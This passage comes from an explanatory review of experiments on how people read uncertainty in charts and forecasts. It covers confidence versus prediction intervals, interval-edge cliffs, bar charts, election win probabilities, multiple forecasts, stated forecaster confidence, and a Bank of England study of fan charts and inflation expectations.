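People offered too much with every display, but those who saw confidence intervals offered the most. The payment slider started at the maximum of 250, which may have raised all the offers. Participants also received a flat fee, so overpaying cost them nothing. Neither problem explains the differences between groups, since everyone had the same slider and fee.

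In the second experiment, participants also placed 100 balls on a scale to show where they expected 100 slides to land. They got the averages about right with every display, but people who had seen confidence intervals placed the balls too close together, as one would expect if they took the interval as the range for individual slides.

Some people in that experiment saw a much better boulder, with a 76% chance of winning, which was 19 percentage points higher than the weaker boulder's. Among people shown confidence intervals, the average estimate was only 3 points higher for the better boulder, and many estimates for the weaker boulder were already close to 100%. With prediction intervals or animated draws, the average estimate was 10 points higher, about half of the true difference.

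Three of the fixes are easy to apply. Describing both intervals in the caption cut the gap between the two groups' payments from 30 to 18 Ice Dollars. Stretching the axis to the width of the prediction interval helped somewhat, but people still offered 70 Ice Dollars. Replacing the confidence interval with a prediction interval worked better than either, and about as well as animated draws.

Even readers with statistical training confuse uncertainty about an average with the spread of individual outcomes. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (2023), Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. These experts also overestimated treatment effects when a chart showed only the uncertainty about the average. Their estimates were more accurate when the chart also showed the spread of individual outcomes.

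Hiding the spread of outcomes can also change how people explain differences between social groups. In *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022), people were more inclined to attribute a group's results to its members' personal qualities when they saw only averages than when they saw prediction intervals. Seeing only averages makes it easy to forget that many members of the lower group do better than many members of the higher one.

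### Treating the edge of an interval as a cliff

The ends of a 95% interval are set by convention, and a value just outside is almost as plausible as one just inside. Researchers still often call an effect real if the 95% confidence interval excludes zero and dismiss it otherwise. This is the same as checking whether the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the true effect were zero.

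In *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (2020), Helske, Helske and colleagues tested whether drawing a 95% interval differently would make its boundary seem less important. They showed researchers who use statistics the results of imaginary drug trials and asked them to rate their confidence that the drug had an effect on a slider from 0 to 100. The formats included text giving the interval and the p-value, a gradient plot that was solid across the 95% interval and faded beyond it, and a violin plot that also narrowed towards its ends.

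The table shows how far average confidence fell, in points out of 100, when the p-value rose from 0.04 to 0.06. In the first experiment, participants judged whether one average differed from zero. In the second, they compared a treatment group with a control group.

| Format | One average (113 researchers) | Two groups (37 researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Text with p-value | 19 | – |
| Interval plot | 23 | 7 |
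| Gradient plot | 10 | 1 |
| Violin plot | 13 | 1 |
| Violin plot in distinct steps | – | 6 |

The evidence is almost the same at these two p-values. If every effect size seemed equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the effect is positive would be one minus half the p-value, which is 98% in the first case and 97% in the second. Confidence in making a claim isn't quite the same as this probability, but a drop of about 20 points in that confidence is hard to justify.

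Helske and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to the first experiment. For an average participant, it estimated a drop of 29 points with the interval plot and 15 with either the gradient or the violin plot. The drop for the text with a p-value fell between these, so replacing that text with an ordinary interval plot apparently made the drop slightly larger. Specialists in statistics and machine learning showed the largest drops.

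The second experiment is much weaker evidence because it had few participants and most formats produced no clear cliff. Comparing two intervals may be harder, which would leave people less sure on both sides of the boundary. In both experiments, many participants probably already had strong opinions about the misuse of p-values, because the team recruited partly through groups interested in the subject. Every chart also came with an explanation. For both reasons, the researchers expect the cliff to be larger among scientists in general. Participants didn't have to act on their answers, but in practice the cliff could lead someone to approve one treatment and drop another on nearly identical evidence.

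Part of the effect may come from the short lines capping each end of an ordinary error bar. Helske and colleagues had heard this argument but found no studies supporting it. In *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts*, Potter and Castro have since observed people relying on end caps when they read several forecasts together. An experiment that changed only the caps would be a better test.

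People who see a sharp boundary may also assume that all values inside it are equally likely. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013) studied this in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, using prediction intervals for the annual rainfall of fictitious towns, and Joslyn and Savelli cite it as evidence that people imagine a fairly flat distribution. Other experiments, including *Public Understanding of Visual Representations of Uncertainty in Temperature Forecasts* (2015), found that most people imagined a distribution closer to a bell shape, while people who were less comfortable with numbers imagined a flatter one.

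In the temperature example above, 18% of the length of the 95% prediction interval lies below zero, so a reader who assumes that the probability is spread evenly along the interval will put the chance of freezing at 18% instead of 10.6%. In LeClerc's game, where salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 16.7%, this reader would salt a road that should have been left unsalted.

### Thinking that a bar contains the outcomes

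When a bar shows an average, its top marks the centre of the data. If bus waits average 10 minutes and vary evenly around that, a 13-minute wait is as likely as a 7-minute one. But Newman and Scholl showed in 2012 that people judge values inside such a bar to be more likely than values equally far above its top, as if the bar contained the data. This *within-the-bar bias* would lead a rider to underestimate the chance of a long wait and perhaps leave too late to make a connection.

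The bias has also appeared in medical decisions. *Estimating Bar Graph Averages* (Kang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which medical professionals misread bar graphs of patients' blood glucose and adjusted treatment unnecessarily, even though the graphs correctly showed normal levels.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of research on presenting uncertainty, reports that adding error bars does little to help. It also reports that Correll and Gleicher (2014) found people's judgements were closer to the actual probabilities with gradient and violin plots, which look the same above and below the average. Another experiment, which Kang and colleagues summarise, almost eliminated the bias by removing the bar's shading and outline and keeping the confidence interval. But this leaves an ordinary interval plot, which people can misread in all the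 ways described above.

Bars also distort a simpler task, estimating the average of several values. Kang and colleagues asked 52 students to mark the average height of eight bars or eight points. Students who saw bars placed the average too close to the base, and the gap between them and the students who saw points grew as the bars got taller. In later experiments, adding confidence intervals or borders made no difference, but dividing the bars into differently shaded layers reduced the bias, as did telling people to work from a dot at the end of each bar. These fixes may not help people judge outcomes around a single average, because that requires imagining data the chart doesn't show.

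*How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) uses "within-the-bar bias" for a different mistake, the belief discussed earlier that all values along an error bar are equally likely (a flat distribution). Neither mistake applies directly to a bar chart of binned probabilities, like the one in the influenza experiment, because its bars show probabilities rather than averages.

### Confusing a chance of winning with a share of the vote

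Election forecasts often include two percentages that look alike, a candidate's expected share of the vote and their chance of winning. Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate in a two-person race to get 52% of the vote, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The candidate wins with anything above 50%, which is one standard deviation below the forecast, so the chance of winning is 84%. If the expected share rises to 54%, the chance of winning rises to 98%. Someone who mistakes either probability for a vote share will expect a landslide in a fairly close race.

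Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, compared forecasts of the chance of winning with forecasts of vote share. Forecasts of the chance of winning confused many people and made them more certain of the result than vote share forecasts did. In a game where people could pay to vote for their team and earned money if it won, they voted less when the forecast gave one side a high chance of winning, while vote share forecasts had no clear effect.

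Even a player who understood the forecast perfectly might save the money and not vote in such a game, because a single vote is less likely to decide a lopsided contest. The drop in voting therefore can't show by itself how many players confused a probability with a vote share.

The result is also hard to apply to a real election. One vote almost never decides a national contest, even a close one, and people vote out of duty, habit or party loyalty. Many also vote because of other contests on the same ballot, and some never see a forecast. Westwood and colleagues found that Americans who expected a decisive result in 2016 were less likely to report voting, but this may be because people who care less about politics are more likely both to expect an easy win and to stay at home.

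Following the rain forecasts and also giving the chance of losing might not be enough here, because "84% to 16%" still looks like a vote count. A safer label would name both quantities: "Expected vote: 52%. Chance of winning: 84%."

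## Showing several forecasts, or doubt about the forecast itself

A label such as "Chance of winning: 84%" is only as reliable as the model that produced it, and another forecaster may put the same chance at 70%. A single distribution can't show how much forecasters disagree or whether a forecaster doubts their own model. Designers can add either to a chart, but it isn't obvious how readers should use that information.

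### Two rules for three rain forecasts

In *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025) use three weather apps to introduce the problem. One gives a 60% chance of rain, another 30% and the third 25%, and you have no reason to trust one more than another. Suppose carrying an umbrella counts as 4 points of nuisance whatever the weather, and getting wet without one counts as 10. With a single forecast, you should take the umbrella if it gives at least a 40% chance of rain.

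One rule is to treat the three forecasts as equally likely to be right, average them and maximise the expected payoff. The average is 38.3%, so you leave the umbrella at home. Another rule is to give the worst case the most weight. In its strict form, called *maximin expected utility*, you find each action's lowest expected payoff across the forecasts, then choose the action whose lowest payoff is highest. Carrying the umbrella has a payoff of −4 under every forecast. Leaving it behind has an expected payoff of −6 under the 60% forecast, so you take it.

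A more general rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. The *optimism index* γ is the weight on the best case, from 0 (only the worst case counts) to 1 (only the best case counts). You take the umbrella if γ × 25% + (1 − γ) × 60% is at least 40%, which is true for any γ up to 0.57.

| Rule | Chance of rain used | Expected payoff without umbrella | Expected payoff with umbrella | Choice |
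|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 38.3% | −3.83 | −4 | Leave it |
| Worst case only (γ = 0) | 60% | −6 | −4 | Take it |
| Halfway between worst and best (γ = 0.5) | 42.5% | −4.25 | −4 | Take it |
| Best case only (γ = 1) | 25% | −2.5 | −4 | Leave it |

Averaging earns the most in the long run if the forecasts are equally likely to be right. But you can have no reason to prefer one forecast without knowing that they are equally good. The average also depends on how many forecasts you happen to see. If a fourth app copies the 60% forecast, the average rises to 43.8% and you take the umbrella, although you have learned nothing about the weather. The worst-case rule doesn't have this problem, but under it one poorly made forecast can determine your choice. The rule does fit many people's preference for betting on an event with a well-established 50% chance over one whose chance is 50% only as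 an average of very different guesses.

Decision theorists disagree about which rule is right, so studies that show people several forecasts have no agreed rational benchmark like the one for the car park. An experiment can show which rule people's decisions resemble, but researchers must choose a rule before they can judge how good the decisions were.

### Separate curves or outer bounds

Sarma and colleagues compared two ways of drawing seven forecasts of the night's low temperature. One chart showed all seven cumulative probability curves. The other, called a *probability box* or p-box, showed only the two outermost curves. They expected the separate curves to encourage averaging and the box to draw attention to the worst case.

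The 156 participants had to protect alpacas in Peru from the cold. Sending blankets cost $1,000 a night, and a freezing night without blankets cost $5,000, so blankets were worth sending when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Everyone first made 18 decisions from single forecasts, so the researchers could estimate the threshold people used. They then made 12 decisions from sets of seven forecasts, with either the separate curves or the box. Participants didn't know that these 12 decisions had no effect on their bonuses. To pay for them, the team would have had to decide which rule was correct.

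People leaned towards the worst case with both charts. The average γ was 0.23 with the box (95% credible interval 0.16 to 0.29) and 0.26 with the separate curves (0.18 to 0.32), a negligible difference. The strategies people described differed more. With the box, 32 of 76 people said they mainly used the coldest forecast and 13 said they used the average or median. With the separate curves, 20 of 80 said they mainly used the coldest forecast and 33 said they used the average, the median or the majority.

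People were cautious about which forecast to believe, but not cautious enough about the risk itself. On single forecasts, the average participant was as likely as not to send blankets at a 31% chance of freezing, well above the correct threshold of 20%. The two tendencies nearly cancel out. In one of the 12 sets, the forecast chances of freezing ranged from 6% to 41% and averaged 19%. Someone with a γ of 0.25 would treat this as a 32% chance, which is almost exactly the average participant's threshold. The decision on this set is also close for someone who averages the forecasts and uses the correct threshold, and on the other 11 sets the estimates imply the same decisions as averaging. Someone following a strict worst-case rule would send blankets on this set and on two safer ones. Anyone who looked only at the final decisions could therefore conclude that people had averaged the forecasts.

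The second experiment used sets of 20 curves in which 19 lay close to one edge and a single outlier formed the other. When the outlier was the warmest forecast, the average γ was 0.14 (0.08 to 0.22), so people almost ignored it. When the outlier was the coldest forecast, γ rose to 0.64 (0.55 to 0.71). Someone who dropped the outlier and averaged the rest would have a γ of about 0.17 in the first case and 0.85 in the second. Most people therefore partly discounted even a warning of severe cold if only one forecaster gave it. The model's estimates of γ varied a lot between people, with 39% above 0.8 and 31% below 0.5.

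Discounting an outlier can be a mistake, depending on why it differs. If the other 19 forecasters share a bad assumption, the outlier may be the only useful warning. A box looks the same however many forecasts lie near each edge, so readers have no visual reason to discount the outlier, but they also can't tell a lone eccentric forecast from a well-supported one.

At least 23 people said they had been cautious to keep the alpacas alive, but one person described sending blankets at a 40% risk as the most conservative choice. Among people whose threshold the researchers could work out, 70% used one above 20%.

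### Full sets and summaries

During the COVID-19 pandemic, more than 20 teams sent weekly forecasts to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency's website showed the individual forecasts on one chart and a summary built from their medians on another. *Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts* (Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff, 2025) tested whether it matters if a visitor looks at only one of these charts.

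In the first experiment, 309 people saw ten of the agency's forecasts as a full set, a summary, or both. Those who started with one display later saw both. Participants gave a 95% range for the next week's cases and advised imaginary friends on whether to send their unvaccinated child back to school. The friends' limit was 300 new cases per 100,000 people. The outliers in the set were all high, so the researchers expected the full set to produce higher estimates, wider ranges and more cautious advice.

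People responded differently to the full set and the summary, apparently because of the outliers. Once they had seen both displays, it made little difference which came first. This is reassuring because people often stick too closely to the first advice they receive. A second experiment sorted the forecasts by median, by interval width or at random, with the same result. The practical risk is that a visitor never clicks through from one display to the other.

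People discounted outliers in the alpaca experiment, but the outlier there was one curve in 20, and they still gave the coldest curve some weight. A high forecast is harder to dismiss when there are only ten forecasts and the question is about the range of possible cases. Showing the full set does not always make people more cautious. Yang and colleagues describe research in which people expected less hurricane damage after seeing individual storm paths than after seeing a cone. They also describe research in which flood experts who saw individual forecasts were more inclined to wait before ordering an evacuation.

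A summary can be more accurate than the forecasts it combines. The agency's median forecasts of COVID-19 deaths were better calibrated than most of the individual models, meaning that the share of outcomes inside their stated intervals was closer to the share promised. But a summary can also hide a disagreement that affects the decision. Suppose two forecasters each give tomorrow's low at the car park a standard deviation of 2°C, but one centres the forecast on −2°C and the other on 8°C. The chance of freezing is 84% under the first forecast and close to zero under the second. The average of these chances is 42%, far above the 9.1% at which salting becomes worthwhile. Averaging the positions of the two curves instead gives a single forecast centred on 3°C, with a 6.7% chance of freezing, so you would leave the car park unsalted. A summary built from the medians of the two forecasts would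 lead to the same mistake.

Padilla, Potter, Castro and two colleagues ran two experiments with 500 people each. Charts showed two forecasts in one experiment and four in the other, as medians alone, 95% intervals, bands of one standard deviation, density plots or hypothetical outcome plots. The forecasts agreed either closely or hardly at all. Many participants tried to average the forecasts by eye to predict the outcome. Others picked one forecast and ignored the rest, which discards the information in the disagreement.

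Some participants relied on accidental features of the drawing, such as the point where two forecasts cross. In the car park example, the two density curves cross at 3°C, which both forecasters consider unlikely. Participants only had to predict an outcome, so the experiments don't show how much these habits would worsen decisions.

### Drawing fewer lines

Charts quickly become unreadable when they show every forecast, and earlier research suggests showing at most six to nine lines. Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Striking a Balance*, tested charts that combine only some of the forecasts. They used 24 to 44 real forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths from each of five dates, and told participants only that the data concerned "a type of disease".

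The simplest of the partly combined charts sorts the forecasts into eight groups by where they end and draws one line from each group. Another merges forecasts wherever they come close, forming a network of shared paths. The team compared these with charts showing every forecast, an interval plot, violin and density plots at each date, and the mean alone. Each participant used one kind of chart, clicked on the number of deaths they expected in four weeks and marked a range. After seeing the actual number, they rated their surprise from 0 to 100. The team collected 14 measures in all, including ratings of trust and effort.

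The table compares each chart with one that draws every forecast. That chart had an average error of about 92 pixels, on a chart 600 pixels high, and an average surprise of 47. Negative numbers are better.

| Chart | Error, first experiment (695 people) | Surprise, first experiment | Error, second experiment (389 people) | Surprise, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight representative lines | −14.7 | −9.0 | −10.0 | −8.6 |
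| Merged paths, darker where more forecasts agree | +7.4 | +6.1 | – | – |
| Merged paths without shading | – | – | −6.0 | −6.7 |
| Interval plot | +3.3 | +5.7 | – | – |
| Violin plot | +3.8 | +11.5 | +0.9 | +8.0 |
| Density plot | +10.4 | +11.2 | – | – |
| Mean alone | +4.2 | +9.6 | – | – |

All the differences in surprise were statistically significant. The differences in error were significant only for the eight lines and the density plot, and in the second experiment the advantage of the eight lines was barely significant (p = 0.049).

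The team added the eight-line chart to the first experiment seven weeks late. The people who used the chart had an average age of 34, compared with 43 for the whole sample, so its good results might have come from differences between its users and the other participants. The team therefore ran the second experiment, in which the improvements in error and surprise appeared again but the apparent reduction in effort did not.

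A more serious problem is that *Striking a Balance* scored people against what happened on only five dates. Most of the forecasts came close to the outcome on only one of them. On the others, someone who read the consensus perfectly could still have a large error, while people using a chart that drew attention to unusual forecasts might score well. The eight-line chart does draw attention to unusual forecasts, because a group containing one forecast gets the same kind of line as a group containing 20. That could make people's estimates worse when the consensus is right. An experiment would need many more dates, or a score based on the forecasts themselves, to separate better reading from luck.

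A designer could restore the missing information by making the lines for larger groups darker or thicker. *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (2026) tested both methods on charts with nine climate forecasts and found that neither harmed people's perception of the distribution. In *Striking a Balance*, however, shading the merged paths seems to have backfired. People with this chart gave ranges that contained the outcome less often than the ranges from people who saw every forecast, and one participant said they used only the darkest lines to set their range. Without the shading, ranges contained the outcome more often but were about a quarter wider.

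Readers can also be allowed to choose how many forecasts they see. In *Effects of Forecast Number, Order, and Cost in Multiple Forecast Visualizations*, Matzen, Stites and colleagues (2024) showed people one wind-speed forecast and let them add up to 19 more before deciding. They varied the risk, the cost of extra forecasts and whether the first forecast was the lowest, the highest or the one closest to the mean. After at least two additions, people in all three order groups had the same information, so the design can separate the effect of what people see first from the effect of what they know. The effect of order is relevant to any website that shows one forecast first and hides the rest behind a button.

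### Stating confidence in the forecast

A forecaster may have doubts about a single forecast that the model doesn't include, perhaps because a weather station has failed, and can state them in words. Padilla, Powell, Kay and Hullman tested this in 2021 with the alpaca scenario that Sarma and colleagues later borrowed. Participants saw a quantile dotplot of the night's low temperature and a statement that the forecaster's confidence was low, medium or high. They used both, and low confidence made their decisions more cautious.

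*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* extends this to forecasts over time. Participants played the operators of an electrical grid in a fire-prone area. Each chart showed the past hour's wind speed and a forecast for the next hour with a 50% interval. Participants decided whether to turn the power off in case the wind rose above 50 mph. They earned 5 cents if their choice turned out to be correct, paid 2 cents whenever they turned the power off, and lost 10 cents if they left it on and the wind crossed the limit.

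If *p* is the chance of crossing, the expected payoff is 5*p* − 2 cents for turning the power off and 5 − 15*p* cents for leaving it on. The two are equal when *p* is 35%. The charts showed chances of 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95%, so the best policy was to turn the power off at 50% and above.

In the first experiment, 296 people each saw 36 forecasts, some with a caption stating low or high confidence and some with none. High confidence made little difference except at a 95% risk, where people turned the power off more often. Low confidence had a clear effect at three levels of risk. At a 25% risk, it raised the log odds of turning the power off by 0.61, which multiplies the odds by 1.84. A person who would otherwise turn it off 30% of the time would then do so 44% of the time.

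The last three columns show what the effects would mean for people with different starting rates.

| Risk on the chart | Effect of low confidence, log odds (95% credible interval) | Starting from 30% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +0.61 (0.35 to 0.87) | 44% | 65% | 81% |
| 50% | −0.30 (−0.56 to −0.04) | 24% | 43% | 63% |
| 75% | −0.54 (−0.85 to −0.25) | 20% | 37% | 58% |

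A low-confidence caption made people more likely to turn the power off when the risk was just below the threshold, and less likely when it was above. The second effect doesn't fit the worst-case rule, under which doubt should never make anyone more willing to leave the power on. It also differs from the 2021 result, in which doubt led to caution. People seem to have taken the caption as a reason to be less sure of whatever the chart suggested.

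Such a response could be sensible if low confidence means that the true risk is closer to 50% than the forecast is. A stated risk of 25% might then be 40%, which justifies turning the power off. But a stated risk of 75% might be 60%, which is still well above the threshold for turning it off. The researchers leave open how much a low-confidence label should change a decision. Under their scoring, which used the probabilities on the charts, all three shifts cost people money. The shift at 75% cost the most, because leaving the power on at that risk was worth 8 cents less on average than turning it off.

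Two further experiments, with 314 and 312 people, compared the caption with visual signals of low, medium and high confidence. Under the chart, some participants saw an icon that varied in blur, transparency or colour. Others saw the signal on the interval itself, which was coloured, made more transparent or surrounded by a grey "fog" that was darker when confidence was lower. The designers used fog because blurring the interval would have made it look wider.

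Most of these signals worked much like the text, but with transparent icons and fog, low confidence pushed people further towards turning the power off. Suppose a person reading text would turn it off half the time, whether confidence was low or high. If they saw transparent icons instead, and still turned it off half the time under high confidence, they would turn it off 72% of the time under low confidence (the effect is 0.94 in log odds, with a 95% credible interval of 0.52 to 1.36). With fog, the figure would be 65%.

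Fog may have had this effect because people took its dark edge as a sign of danger, and they tended to rate it that way afterwards. They also strongly associated the red, yellow and green signals with danger, but they made similar decisions with those colours and with text. Text had the highest average rating for conveying uncertainty, though not reliably higher than the colours. A plain caption is therefore a reasonable default. A "medium" confidence level may not be worth including, since its effects didn't differ consistently from those of high confidence.

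*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* also mentions research in which experienced grid operators responded to different displays much as the public did but tolerated far less risk. The effects in the table may therefore differ in size for professionals, even if their direction is the same.

### Doubts that no model contains

In *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, a blog post from a graduate seminar on forecasting, Recht (2026) objects that researchers usually reduce uncertainty to error bars. The probability attached to a prediction interval depends on a chain of modelling choices that nobody can verify, and no further calculation can measure the doubt about those choices. Recht jokes that a good engineer will just double the error bars. In the car park example, doubling the smallest standard deviation, from 2°C to 4°C, raises the chance of freezing from 0.6% to 10.6%, so a night that clearly needed no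 salt now needs it. The decision to salt would then depend on a safety factor with no basis in data.

Recht accepts that a probability can help someone decide whether to take an umbrella, but doubts that an interval or a fan chart for economic growth changes policy. Recht thinks people mostly want to know what to do if the forecast is wrong and how to recover.

Showing several forecasts answers part of this objection, because the differences between them show how much the modelling choices matter. But if all the forecasters left out the same thing, even the outer bounds of a p-box will be too narrow. A statement of low confidence can express doubt that isn't represented in any model, and the power experiments show that people take such statements into account. However, an operator can't learn from "low confidence" whether the wind is more likely to be stronger or weaker than forecast, or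 what to prepare for.

These experiments can't test Recht's main claim, because participants could only act or not act and had no way to prepare for the forecast failing. A better test would add a third option, such as paying a little to keep a repair crew on standby. It could also compare a plain "low confidence" label with one that explains what might go wrong, such as "The nearest wind sensor is offline, so gusts may be stronger than shown."

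## How the format affects trust and expectations after a forecast misses

Most of the experiments so far ended once people had acted on a forecast. Anyone who publishes forecasts every quarter or at every election also needs people to keep listening after a forecast turns out wrong.

A point forecast of something like inflation is nearly always wrong. Suppose a central bank forecasts 2%, its errors have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and inflation comes in at 3.2%. People who saw only "2%" can't tell whether this was an ordinary error or a sign of a bad model, whereas a 90% band from 0.4% to 3.6% would have shown them that the bank allowed for a result this high. The band may protect the bank's reputation, but it may also make the forecast look less authoritative, so that people give it less weight from the start.

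Forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes have a similar problem. *In Dice We Trust*, by Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, cites a final-day forecast that gave Hillary Clinton a 71% chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election. Donald Trump therefore had a 29% chance, but many people distrusted forecasts after he won. There was already a hint from Joslyn and LeClerc's road-salting game that showing uncertainty helps, at least when people see accurate forecasts first.

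### Six ways to draw an inflation forecast

In the Bank of England staff working paper *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing uncertainty reduces a forecaster's influence at first and protects it later. To choose a display for the test, they surveyed 300 members of the UK public and 75 experts, including economics PhD students, financial journalists and central bank staff. Each person saw five charts of invented inflation data.

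The fan chart had 70% and 90% bands, the range covered 99% of outcomes, and the box plot marked the 50% and 99% intervals. A "speedometer" showed the forecast as a needle on a dial, with a probability for each coloured zone. The dot plot resembled one that the US Federal Reserve publishes, in which each dot is one forecaster's best guess. It therefore shows disagreement between forecasters, unlike a quantile dotplot.

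The table shows the estimated share of correct answers. The combined score gives half its weight to finding the most likely value and half to three questions about uncertainty, two of which are in the table.

| Format | Most likely value, public | Whether outcomes near the forecast are likelier, public | Probability of a given range, public | Probability of a given range, experts | Combined score, public |
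|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 80% | 54% | Under 1% | 0% | 0.61 |
| Fan chart | 79% | 68% | 50% | 80% | 0.71 |
| Range | 81% | 60% | 17% | 6% | 0.64 |
| Dot plot | 78% | 60% | Under 1% | 0% | 0.59 |
| Box plot | 74% | 59% | 42% | 29% | 0.66 |
| Speedometer | 86% | 65% | 42% | 65% | 0.73 |

Both groups found the point forecast easiest to understand, with average ratings of 4.9 out of 7 from the public and 6.2 from the experts. The fan chart came second (4.1 and 5.8) and the speedometer last (3.3 and 3.4). But half of the public thought the point forecast showed little uncertainty, although it gives no information about uncertainty. More than three quarters also gave a specific probability after seeing a point forecast or a dot plot, even though neither contains one.

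McMahon and colleagues conclude that the fan chart does best overall, but this is true only if popularity counts. On accuracy alone, the speedometer scored slightly higher with the public under all three weightings they tried. The scoring also undervalued the point forecast. The right answer to the probability question was that the chart didn't show this information, and nearly all the experts gave that answer, but it was marked wrong. The formats also stated different probabilities, so some of the differences in results may come from the charts' content rather than their appearance. The survey shows that many people can read a fan chart, but it is weaker evidence that a fan chart works better than a box plot or speedometer.

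### A forecast, a miss and a new forecast

The main experiment compared fan charts with point forecasts. About 800 people from a representative UK sample played two rounds each, which gives the 1,600 observations in the paper. In each round they saw 12 years of inflation in an imaginary economy, along with the central bank's past forecasts, and went through four steps:

1. They forecast inflation for the next three years and gave a range for each year.
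2. They saw the bank's forecast for those years and could revise their own.
3. They learned the first year's inflation, which differed from the bank's forecast by a randomly chosen error, and revised their forecasts for the other two years.
4. They saw the bank's new forecast and revised once more.

The bank gave point forecasts in one round and fan charts with a 70% or 90% band in the other. Because the economy was simulated, the researchers could make sure that the bank's forecasts were the best possible and that the bands contained the stated share of outcomes. Participants earned more if their forecasts were close to the outcome and if their ranges contained it, and narrow ranges paid more than wide ones.

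The researchers measured how far each person's forecast for the final year was from the bank's. Economists call expectations *anchored* when this distance is small. At the start, 65% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the bank's. The share rose to 90% once people had seen the bank's forecast. The miss erased that gain, returning the share to 65%, and the new forecast restored most of it, raising the share to 84%.

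People's reactions depended on the direction of the miss. Suppose the bank expects inflation to be 3% this year and 2% in two years' time. The paper calls the error "lucky" if inflation comes in at 2.5%, closer to the long-term forecast, and "unlucky" if it comes in at 4%, further away. Among people shown point forecasts, an unlucky error left their expectations about a quarter of a percentage point further from the bank's than a lucky one did.

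The table shows, in percentage points, how much the fan chart changed this distance compared with the point forecast. A negative number means people who saw fan charts stayed closer to the bank. The 95% intervals in brackets are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Stage | Both rounds | First round only |
|---|---|---|
| After the bank's first forecast | +0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) | +0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) |
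| After a miss of any kind | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.02) | +0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) |
| After a lucky miss | +0.03 (0.00 to 0.06) | +0.04 (−0.01 to 0.10) |
| After an unlucky miss | −0.05 (−0.09 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.07 to 0.06) |
| After a large unlucky miss | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.03) | −0.06 (−0.15 to 0.04) |
| After a large unlucky miss with inflation too high | −0.25 (−0.37 to −0.14) | −0.15 (−0.28 to −0.02) |
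| After the new forecast, following any miss | +0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) | +0.04 (0.00 to 0.08) |
| After the new forecast, following a large unlucky miss with inflation too high | −0.04 (−0.13 to 0.05) | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The fan chart slightly reduced the bank's influence at first, and it made no clear difference on average across all the misses in the experiment. It helped after large unlucky errors, but probably only those in which inflation was higher than forecast. The paper gives no separate estimate for large unlucky errors in which inflation was lower than forecast. But if the two kinds were about equally common, an average effect of −0.12 across both kinds and an effect of −0.25 for the upward errors imply almost no effect for the downward ones.

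The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The 0.25 comes from a model that compares each person's responses across the two rounds. Without that comparison, the same data gave about 0.15, the same as in the first round alone. McMahon and colleagues had worried that seeing a fan chart first would make people more doubtful about later point forecasts, which would hide some of the difference between the formats. This may explain why the initial disadvantage was larger in the first round, but it can't explain why the benefit was smaller there.

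In their conclusion, they describe the fan chart as an insurance policy whose benefit is about five times its cost, using a cost of 0.05 and a benefit of 0.26. The table's main estimates make the ratio about eight to one, and the first round makes it three to one. Whether such insurance is worth having also depends on how often it pays out. On the main estimates for expectations after a miss, the fan chart breaks even if about one miss in ten is of the worst kind. On the first-round estimates it would have to be one in four. (This assumes that a given distance from the bank's forecast is equally harmful after any kind of miss.)

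The result depends on the type of error, so it matters whether the researchers planned to separate lucky from unlucky misses. Mcmahon (2025, *Understanding Uncertainty*) registered the project two days after its listed start date, with a plan for 1,800 participants. The public part of the registration describes measuring how people update their beliefs but doesn't mention lucky or unlucky misses. Parts of the entry are private, so the researchers may still have planned the split. The result for the worst misses is promising but not settled until another experiment repeats it.

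In their conclusion, McMahon and colleagues also describe the protection as lasting until after the new forecast, but their results don't support this. After unlucky misses, the two formats were statistically indistinguishable once the new forecast was out, and in the first round people who had seen fan charts were, if anything, slightly further from the bank. McMahon and colleagues point out that their participants had a financial reason to keep paying attention. Members of the public might ignore the bank after a bad miss and never see its new forecast, so protection in the meantime would matter more.

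People in the experiment were never asked whether they trusted the bank, so loss of trust is only one possible explanation for why their forecasts moved away from the bank's. Someone who raises their forecast after a surprisingly high inflation figure may simply be learning from the data. This doesn't undermine the comparison between formats, because people were randomly assigned to a format.

### Ranges that were too narrow

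Participants had to choose ranges that would "almost certainly" include the true value. The average range was about 1 percentage point wide, and between 65% and 75% of ranges were narrower than 1.25 points, the span of the middle half of past inflation. So most participants gave a range that one might expect to miss about half the time.

The fan chart slightly widened the ranges people gave for the final year, by 0.07 points when they first saw the bank's forecast and by 0.04 to 0.05 points at the later steps. Most of the effect came from the 90% fan, which initially added 0.12 points, while the 70% fan added 0.02, too little to distinguish from zero. After a large unlucky miss in which inflation was too high, people with the 90% fan gave ranges about 0.18 points wider than people with point forecasts.

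McMahon and colleagues say that this helped people learn how uncertain inflation is, but people still seemed to underestimate the uncertainty by a lot. Their ranges averaged only about 1.1 points, even though they could have copied the edges of the 90% fan. The middle half of possible outcomes in the simulated economy spanned 1.4 points, so a 90% band would be about 3.4 points wide if outcomes were roughly normal. The payment rule may explain some of this gap, because even someone who understood the uncertainty perfectly might have gambled on a narrow range that paid more.

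The width of the fan seemed to matter less for anchoring. The paper reports no significant difference between the two fans, and both helped equally after large unlucky misses. But across all unlucky misses, the 90% fan kept people 0.11 points closer to the bank than the point forecast did, while the 70% fan had no benefit. That would mean the fans differed mainly after small misses, which is hard to explain and may be due to chance.

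### What the Bank of England publishes

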